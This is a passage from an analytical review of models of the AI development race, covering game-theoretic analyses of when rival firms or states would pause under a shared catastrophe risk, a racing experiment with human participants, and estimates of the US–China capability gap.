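| Copying by followers | *Winner Takes All?*, Sytsma; in Burtsev it can accelerate progress |
| Difficulty of testing and checking | *Winner Takes All?*, Burtsev |
| Interference by a rival | Clancy and Naugle; Sytsma tests it as a policy |
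| Public grievance and regulation | *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* only |
| Increasing difficulty of research | Burtsev only |
| Running costs | *Winner Takes All?* only |

Physical resources are the most common restraint, though they appear in different forms. Burtsev lets computing capacity grow at 25% a year whatever the developers do, so it is an outside limit on the race rather than a loop. Clancy and Naugle draw a loop in which growth creates scarcity, scarcity prompts investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay. The delay differs between chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, so a country with plenty of chips may still lack the electricity to run them.

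Interference by a rival restrains only its target. In Clancy and Naugle's diagram, one state's growing AI power threatens another, which responds by degrading the first state's resources. They cite Iran's strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026 as a sign that data centres have become strategic targets. Such an attack reduces the target's capability, but the attacker also takes more risk, and the target may retaliate. Sytsma's milder version is a package of controls on the leader's chips and supply chains. Medium-strength controls, imposed once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the simulated cases where technology did not improve itself, but in only 6.2% of those where it did.

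None of these diagrams has a core loop in which rival developers slow down because they fear a shared disaster. The AI Safety Camp model comes closest, with harm affecting developers through public opinion and the law.

### Are the numbers too precise?

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting exact numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Feedback Loop & Cascade Model* is an example. Its summary puts capability growth at 2.5 times a year and safety improvement at 1.2 times. Over five years, those rates would multiply capability by about 98 and safety by about 2.5, but the summary gives no method for either rate.

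The AI Safety Camp participants reply that being specific is different from being confident. When they had to make their assumptions exact enough to calculate with, they noticed some they had never examined, and their list of unknowns grew. They regard the diagram as the main product and use the simulation mostly to check that the diagram is consistent. Users can change the settings to match their own beliefs and see how the results change.

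This is a good reason to build a model, but a weaker reason to show its output to other people, who see the curve but not the doubts behind it. The participants also took implausible results as a sign that the logic needed changing. That is reasonable when exploring a subject, but it means a plausible curve is not independent evidence for the model. They did not test how sensitive the results are to the settings, citing limited time and tools, and left that for future work.

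| Model | Source of the numbers | Sensitivity tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* | Builders' judgement, on scales from 0 to 1 | None yet |
| *Winner Takes All?* | Ratings such as "very strong", with no method | None reported |
| Clancy and Naugle | No simulation yet | None |
| Sytsma | Economic data and past technologies for some parameters, wide guesses for others | 4,000 runs, plus 20% changes to key parameters |
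| Burtsev | Expert forecasts for the basic pace, illustrative values for the feedback | Several parameters varied |

Sytsma did the most testing and found that changing key parameters by 20% almost never altered the outcome of the example scenarios. Sytsma based some parameters on evidence, such as the spread of smartphones and the time it takes to build chip factories, but acknowledged that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and drew their values from anywhere between 0 and 1.

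The overall frequencies are less reliable. In about half of the runs (2,024 of 4,000), the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. But Sytsma drew the parameter for technological self-reinforcement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the lead should have reinforced itself in about 2,500 runs. Of those, 1,942 (about 78%) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 82 of the remaining runs, roughly 1,500 (about 5%). A different range would have produced a very different overall frequency, so the runs show which mechanism matters most in the model but are weak evidence of how likely dominance is.

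Burtsev's dates depend just as heavily on the gain a, which nobody has measured. Raising it from 0.5 to 15, with everything else fixed, shortens the predicted time to AGI from about 21 years to four and a half.

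## Would self-interested rivals slow down to avoid a shared disaster?

The loop diagrams leave out developers' fear of a disaster that would ruin them all, which could restrain them. Economists have modeled this restraint with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They assume selfish rivals and no regulator, and work out when the rivals would still slow down.

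Some heads of AI companies say they would slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

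### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. The frontier is the leading firm's capability, and D is how far the frontier is above safety.

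While D is zero or less, nothing can go wrong. Above safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good can strike at any time. Its hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate may rise with D but never falls. Until disaster strikes, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

π₁ = e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two capabilities. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when both advance. They discount future profits at rate r.

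The two most important strategies are racing and pacing. A racing firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses a point at which to pause and wait for its rival or for safety to catch up. Firms that are level race up to the safety line and then advance along it at speed g. If they are already above the line, they pause until it reaches them, unless it is too far below. The question is which of these strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its strategy alone.

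In this example, α = 1, β = 0.5, r = 0.6 and g = 0.4, time is measured in years, and the hazard is constant anywhere above safety. If two level firms both race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 a year (α − β). If both pace, profits grow at 0.2 a year, because each firm moves at 0.4 of full speed. Pacing together therefore lowers the growth rate by 0.3 but avoids the hazard, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 0.3. In general, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below the cutoff, no promise to pace forever can last, because either firm can break away and race, and it will earn at least as much as if both had raced, whatever its rival does.

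Racing stops being an equilibrium at a higher hazard, (1 − g)α, which is 0.6 here. Suppose a leader is on the safety line and its rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a while, it avoids the hazard during that time but gives up growth at a rate of 0.6 a year. Because the rival doesn't slow down too, nothing offsets this loss, and slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds 0.6.

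| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within a year | Value to each firm if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | 3.33 | 2.50 | Racing |
| 0.45 | 36% | 1.82 | 2.50 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.70 | 50% | 1.25 | 2.50 | Pacing |

The values are multiples of a firm's current annual profit. In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can get stuck racing because neither can bring about pacing by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, which uses different parameters, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway is safer for a short time but loses its lead. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

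The threat of a race can also keep both firms pacing. In the middle row, there is an equilibrium in which both firms pace until one breaks away, after which both race for ever. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. In this version, each firm stays at the safety line because it fears both the disaster and its rival's response.

### How far above safety is too far?

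The pacing strategy does not make firms slow down from every starting point. Existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so two firms above the safety line must accept the hazard and forgo growth until safety catches up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives formulas for the longest wait that evenly matched firms will accept. With a hazard of 0.45, that wait is about six and a half months, and if safety needs longer, both firms race forever. With a hazard of 0.70, the longest wait is about a year, so even when pacing is the equilibrium, firms that start too far ahead of safety do not slow down.

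Shared fear is therefore a restraining loop only within limits, as are the birds that eat budworms. Racing pushes the frontier further above safety (+), the hazard makes firms want to pause (+), and pausing slows the race (−). If the hazard rises as the gap widens, firms at first have a stronger reason to pause. But a wider gap also takes longer to close, and past some point firms would lose more by waiting than they would gain from the reduced hazard.

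Faster safety research widens that range by reducing the growth lost to pacing, but narrows it by making racing less dangerous, since the frontier pulls away from safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as large, so faster safety research favours pacing. In the worked case, raising g from 0.4 to 0.7 halves both cutoffs, to 0.15 and 0.30, which rules out racing at a hazard of 0.45.

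That result depends on the hazard being at full strength as soon as the frontier crosses the safety line. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to D, racing can still be an equilibrium however fast safety moves. With the same α, β and r, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.4 as long as the hazard rises by less than about 1.06 for each unit of distance. At g = 0.9, the limit is about 0.27, and as g approaches 1 it approaches 0.1, not zero. When safety moves almost as fast as the firms, a firm gains little growth by racing but also takes a long time to create much danger, so a gently rising hazard never outweighs the gain.

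Patience also matters in this second case, because the worst hazards come late in a race and a firm that heavily discounts the future gives them little weight. A company that needs to impress investors this year would be harder to restrain than one planning for decades.

### What a deployment lag does

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees what the other is doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also has a version in which a model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a deployment lag of L. A firm that breaks away can then race for a time L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can respond by racing, but the lead is permanent because both firms are then at full speed. In the worked case, a one-year lag gives a lead of 0.6, which makes the firm's profit 35% higher than if the two were level.

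Whether this temptation destroys pacing depends on the hazard. Setting the value of secret racing equal to the value of pacing gives the longest lag that pacing can survive:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | None |
| 0.32 | 2 months |
| 0.35 | 5 months |
| 0.40 | 11 months |
| 0.45 | 18 months |
| 0.55 | 45 months |
| 0.60 and above | Any length |

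A delay in seeing rivals' progress matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make firms slow down. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator work inside the company.

The months in the table are illustrative, and this version bases them on the doubtful assumption that a model is harmless if a company uses it only internally. If such a model could also cause a disaster, a firm racing in secret would face the danger before it earned anything from its lead. A firm that understood this would be less tempted to race in secret.

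### Can rivals stop if they do not trust each other?

*Racing to Ruin*, written two months earlier, models a different kind of slowdown. Two firms advance at full speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped. They continue to earn from what they have already built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competing firms take more risk than one would alone, but only up to a point. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and will then want to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which firms compete for shares of a growing market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and rises exponentially at a rate of 0.4. With one set of the parameters they plot, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 years, when the hazard is 0.43.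 Two rivals would continue for up to 3.5 years, when it is 0.80.

The ceiling can disappear if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then lose business for a long time while the danger continues. In the example that Fudenberg and Koh use for the rest of their analysis (α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and a hazard of 1), racing forever becomes an equilibrium once it takes more than 15 years on average to notice a stop. Noticing sooner than that is a very undemanding requirement, but the result assumes that each firm is certain its rival is willing to stop.

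The outcome changes when a firm thinks that its rival might never stop. Trust is measured by the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rival is willing to stop. If news does not come too fast, trust has three zones. At low trust, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain. At medium trust, willing firms may stop at once or race forever. At high trust, two willing firms might still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds.

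Transparency affects these zones in opposite ways, depending on how firms stop. If one firm stops first and the other follows when it hears, faster news makes stopping first safer. But if they agree to stop together on a set date, faster news gives each firm a reason to break the agreement, since it can race a little longer and stop only when it has proof that its rival has stopped.

The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give the following values when trust, the odds each firm gives that its rival is willing to stop, is 0.09 (a probability of about 8%). The values for "keep the date" and "wait for proof" assume that a willing rival keeps the date. The values for "go first" and "keep racing" assume that a willing rival stops only when it hears that the other firm has stopped.

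| Average time to notice a stop | Keep the date | Wait for proof | Go first | Keep racing | Outcome for willing firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Stop at once, or race for ever |
| 24 months | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 | Race for ever |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Some chance of stopping |

In this example, early stopping disappears when the average delay in checking on a rival falls below about 28 months and returns when it falls below about seven. At 40 months, checking takes so long that a firm prefers to stop on the agreed date. At 24 months, waiting for proof that its rival has stopped is slightly better for a firm than keeping to the date, so the agreement collapses, and stopping first is still too risky to take its place. At six months, stopping first is better than racing.

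The restored guarantee is weaker than the original. With a six-month delay in news, it ensures only that two willing firms race for ever with a probability of at most 90%. Instant news lowers this limit only to about 30%. At such low trust, both firms are willing to stop in fewer than 1% of cases anyway. If p is 50%, the limit is below 1% even with the six-month delay. Over this range, raising trust lowers the limit far more than speeding up the news does.

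The two Fudenberg and Koh models therefore give different results on transparency, partly because a slowdown can be undone in one but not in the other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when a firm is caught racing, its rival starts racing too, so faster detection brings faster punishment. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped cannot restart, so it cannot punish a rival that waited for proof. A developer that cancels a training run can usually start another, so the reversible model is more realistic for most slowdowns. Dismantling a data centre would be closer to a permanent stop.

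The stage of the race may matter too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side is close to a breakthrough, less stable. It assumes that nearly all the gains go to the winner, and concludes that racing is then the only rational strategy, even with a risk of extinction. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, neither firm can win for good, and much of what each gains by racing is cancelled out when the other races too. In its worked example, when β, the degree to which rivals take business from each other, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the hazard needed for pacing falls from 0.30 to 0.06. Firms can therefore show restraint even when they compete fiercely for customers, but they may not if one of them can win a prize that ends the competition.

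The prospect of a shared disaster can also restrain rivals less once they have built something very dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that remains dangerous after everyone stops developing it. A firm then stops if λ′/(r + λ) exceeds the profit growth from going further, where λ is the hazard it already faces and λ′ is how fast further development raises that hazard. Suppose r is 0.1, λ′ is 0.2 and profit growth is 0.4. If λ is 0.3, the ratio is 0.5 and the firm stops. If λ is 0.9, the ratio is 0.2 and the firm carries on. It has what they call "nothing left to lose", because it expects to lose everything soon whatever it does.

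### More than two firms

Many more than two companies are trying to build advanced AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which the number of firms can vary. Each firm in the model divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

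When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner, that every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe whether or not it raced, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, but a firm that stays out while others race expects −8. With a one-in-five chance of winning, a firm that races expects 0.2 × 6 − 8 = −6.8, which is better than −8, so it races. In an account from the authors' own policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda gives the same reason, that firms would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so they may as well try to win.

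This reasoning requires that one firm's withdrawal barely changes the danger. A withdrawal changes it a lot when there are two firms, but may change it very little when there are ten. The number of firms matters less if they can all observe each other perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more firms, because each firm that stops there knows the others will see it and stop too. But perfect observation is a strong condition, and it gets harder to meet as the number of firms grows.

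The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources may also improve safety, since each firm can devote more to it. A cap on chips could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. The economists see a case for limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, though this would also protect the incumbents' profits.

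Their model gives more reason for hope about one firm acting alone than the racing equilibrium in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does. If a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. If the firm could quietly speed up again, its competitors would have no reason to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may also support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since common rules reduce the pressure to give up safety.

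### Would states agree to a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state decides once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

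A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states C. For two evenly matched states, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/2(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

and the best response to a rival that races if

C ≥ (sW/2(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) − 1

Here s, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, is 0.85. B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A small σ makes the faster state almost certain to win, which raises the reward for racing.

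| Evenly matched states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the harm is more than 8.9 times that value, both pause whatever the other does. In between, both would prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh found the same three regions for firms, using a quite different model. When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible in which the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.

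The agreement between the models is not very surprising, because both assume that the rivals share a loss large enough to outweigh the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins the race if both pause, but it does so more safely, so what they call a moratorium is closer to pacing than to a ban. States might be less willing to accept an agreement under which nobody would get superintelligence.

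Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite open letters, the safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023, new government safety institutes, and polls such as a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters and polls. The evidence shows that concern was widespread, but a single poll can't show a trend, and a safety institute can test models without slowing anyone down. None of it measures how heavily a government would weigh loss of control against falling behind.

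### What the models take for granted

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rivals know the hazard, which nobody does. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. If a 15% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the hazard would be about 0.016 a year, far below the 0.30 needed in the worked case for *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Rivals facing the lower hazard would pace only if doing so cost them less than 0.016 a year in profit growth. The risk might instead be concentrated in a short period near the end of the race, when it could be high enough to restrain them, but by then they might already be too far above safety to stop.

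The cutoffs are higher when rivals would give up more growth by pacing, so the restraint is weakest when the industry is growing fastest. If AI profits grew a tenth as fast in the worked case (α = 0.1 and β = 0.05), a hazard of 0.03 would be enough to make rivals pace. The same fear could slow a mature industry but not one whose revenue doubles every year.

A disaster that ends everyone's profits is also an extreme case. If we extend the worked case to disasters that can recur and that each take half of both firms' profits, the hazard needed for pacing doubles to 0.60. A disaster that damages one firm and sends its customers to the other is not shared, and the other firm may gain from it. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and executives who also care about the people a disaster would kill would accept pacing at a lower hazard.

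### When rivals disagree about the risk

These models assume that the rivals agree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. The worked case suggests that one firm that sees less danger could prevent permanent pacing, because each firm must separately find it better than racing.

Suppose firm A estimates the hazard at 0.45 and firm B estimates it at 0.20. By B's estimate, racing is worth 3.33 and pacing 2.50, so B races. If the two are level, A can no longer reduce the danger by slowing down, since B's models set the frontier. A would only lose profit, so it races too, and would even if it estimated the hazard at 0.70. If A is ahead and sufficiently worried, it can hold the frontier at the safety line, but only until B catches up. The less worried firm therefore sets the pace. Adding more firms makes this worse because it raises the chance that at least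 one of them dismisses the risk.

Disagreement about the hazard also shortens the longest deployment lag at which pacing holds, even if both firms think the hazard is high enough to justify pacing. If A puts the hazard at 0.55 and B puts it at 0.35, A would keep pacing with a lag of up to 45 months, but B would be tempted to race in secret once the lag exceeded five months.

States behave in much the same way in the moratorium model. If W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and one state puts C at 5 while the other puts it at 1, the less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would have joined a moratorium, but 5 is below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone, so it races too. If it had put C at 10, it would have paused and left its rival with about an 82% chance of winning.

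Disagreement about risk also causes distrust. The rival that never stops in *Racing to Ruin* could be rational, although Fudenberg and Koh describe it as irrational. In their example, a firm that sincerely believed the hazard was below 0.5 would keep going even after its competitor had stopped, because it would think its profits were growing faster than the danger. Inspecting its data centres would show that it was still racing but would not change its mind. To bring it into a slowdown, its rivals would need to offer evidence it accepts about the danger.

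## How does the gap between leader and followers change the pressure to race?

Most of these calculations assume that rivals start level, but in a real race someone is ahead. A common claim is that a narrow lead makes everyone take more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) is an early formal statement of this claim.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

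Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader, with safety s, is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

This is the highest safety level the lead allows. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80% chance.

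Extra teams add danger by narrowing the lead. If e is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, going from two teams to five cuts the top team's average lead from 0.67 to 0.33 and raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. Knowledge of capabilities adds danger too. With two teams, the chance of disaster falls to 33% if each knows only its own capability, and to zero if it doesn't know even that. Fudenberg and Koh took a more favourable view of openness because the firms in their model can respond when a rival breaks away. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so a leader that sees a close rival can only cut corners in advance.

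In this model, the follower never wins and matters only as a threat to the leader. Another version of the claim is that the follower may gamble to catch up. A wide gap may therefore ease the pressure on the leader but make the follower desperate.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people raced each other. The researchers recruited 471 participants from Prolific, an online panel, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, 44% of whom were South African. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself, 2 to 2.4 compared with 0.6 to 1 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds,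 and from then on each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points.

Unsafe choices also built up a private risk. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice was enough to win, and in a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, it carried a 10% risk.

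Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

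They added the 10% group later, after behaviour did not match their original model. It differed from the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One caption reports more Unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the regressions and the discussion indicate fewer, which is more plausible.

The findings about rivals and position are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the registered predictions had failed. The clearest is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in the simplest regression that includes the rival's last move, and 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fuller ones. In the kind of regression they had registered in advance, the figure was 1.3, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

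The effect in the paper's title, that of falling behind, is much weaker. Their fullest regression implies these changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a participant was ahead:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in odds per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Own Safe, rival's Unsafe | −8% |
| Own Unsafe, rival's Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Participants who were ahead were clearly more careful only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe (p = 0.048), and this result is no longer significant when the regression leaves out each participant's first move (p = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that those ahead took more risk.

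The rules of the game also gave followers a reason to be reckless. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a participant too far behind to win lost nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned more in every round. An AI developer in last place, however, could still cause a disaster and suffer from it. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful.

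Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the results with a model of four strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. The model fits best when payoffs barely affect which strategies spread, so the fit is weak evidence for their explanation. There is better evidence for the copying itself, which resembles the escalation loop on a small scale. Copying can also encourage restraint, since participants were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had.

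### How wide is the gap?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American, so the lead has passed back and forth only between American companies.

Most leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning anyone can download them, so the lag between China and the US is easy to confuse with the lag between open and closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimates the lag between open and closed models at 4.4 months, while Epoch estimates it at four. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed ones in July 2026, compared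 with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute compared them only on cybersecurity tasks.

Mozilla, which advocates open models, also calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But by November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China's lag might grow to nine months, after the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American developers made their models harder to copy.

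People disagree about the size of the gap partly because they measure it differently. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. A backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A forward-looking gap is how long China will need to match today's American models, which is longer than the backward-looking gap if Chinese progress is slowing. Differences in test scores are even harder to convert into months. War on the Rocks cites a Stanford report in which the difference on one popular leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, although Epoch still finds a lag of several months.

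Release dates can also understate the lag. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure, for an estimate of about nine months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

### Drafting

People who oppose slowing down often treat China's lag as the amount of time the US can lose before China catches up. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the US was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). This assumes that China would keep its present speed if the US slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the better question is what the gap would be if the US did slow down. ChinaTalk tried to answer that question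 in December 2026 and concluded that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think.

Its argument rests on drafting, a follower's gain from trailing a leader, as a cyclist meets less wind behind another rider. One form is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. American developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. This is expensive, but a follower can avoid much of the expense by training on the resulting model's outputs. For example, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

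Followers also save money on methods the leader has already tested, and on training data, which gets cheaper over time. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical developers, one of which waits a few months and buys the same data for a tenth of the price.

The main estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose figures ChinaTalk reports. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months.

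Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, close to the seven months that Epoch measured. This somewhat supports the estimate, but it also implies that cheaper data, stolen secrets and China's own inventions have done almost nothing to shorten the lead. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. If so, the lead without drafting must be longer than 13 months.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, in the Hindustan Times article, starts from a lag of three to six months and thinks that lag could almost double without distillation.

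### Holding models back for six months

In one of the two slowdowns ChinaTalk considers, American developers keep building at the same speed but wait longer to release each model. If learning from American models speeds up Chinese developers by about six months, and the delay is also six months, they lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries' released models stays roughly the same.

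By ChinaTalk's figures, the best Chinese models are seven months behind the newest American release, which is two months behind American developers' in-house models. Suppose Chinese developers stay seven months behind the newest American release, but their own work keeps them from falling more than 15.5 months behind the in-house models. That limit is the current nine-month gap plus the 6.5 months they gain from distillation.

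| Extra delay before release | Lead of in-house American models | Lead of released American models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 15.5 months | 1.5 months |

A six-month release delay leaves the visible lead unchanged and widens the in-house lead. Beyond 6.5 months, each extra month of delay shortens the visible lead by a month, because Chinese developers have no more progress from American releases to lose. If Chinese progress did not depend on American releases, a six-month delay would leave the in-house lead at nine months and cut the visible lead to one month.

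These are long-run figures. At first, Chinese developers could keep learning from models already released, so the visible lead might shrink before it recovered. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the delay does not slow development. It does lengthen the deployment lag, which makes secret racing more tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

ChinaTalk's other option, restricting the computing power that American developers can use, slows development itself. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so halving an advantage in computing power removes much less than half of the lead it gives. By the institute's figures, a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months, which is 3.25 months per doubling.

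| American advantage in computing power | Lead without imitation | Lead if imitation recovers half | Lead if imitation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

These figures also describe the long-run effect of a lasting cut. Giving up half its computing power would leave the US ahead in either case. Giving up three-quarters would leave it ahead only if drafting became less valuable as the leader slowed. That seems likely, because followers have less to learn from a leader with a smaller advantage, but nobody has measured how quickly the benefit shrinks. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions would eliminate a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

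### What could break the link?

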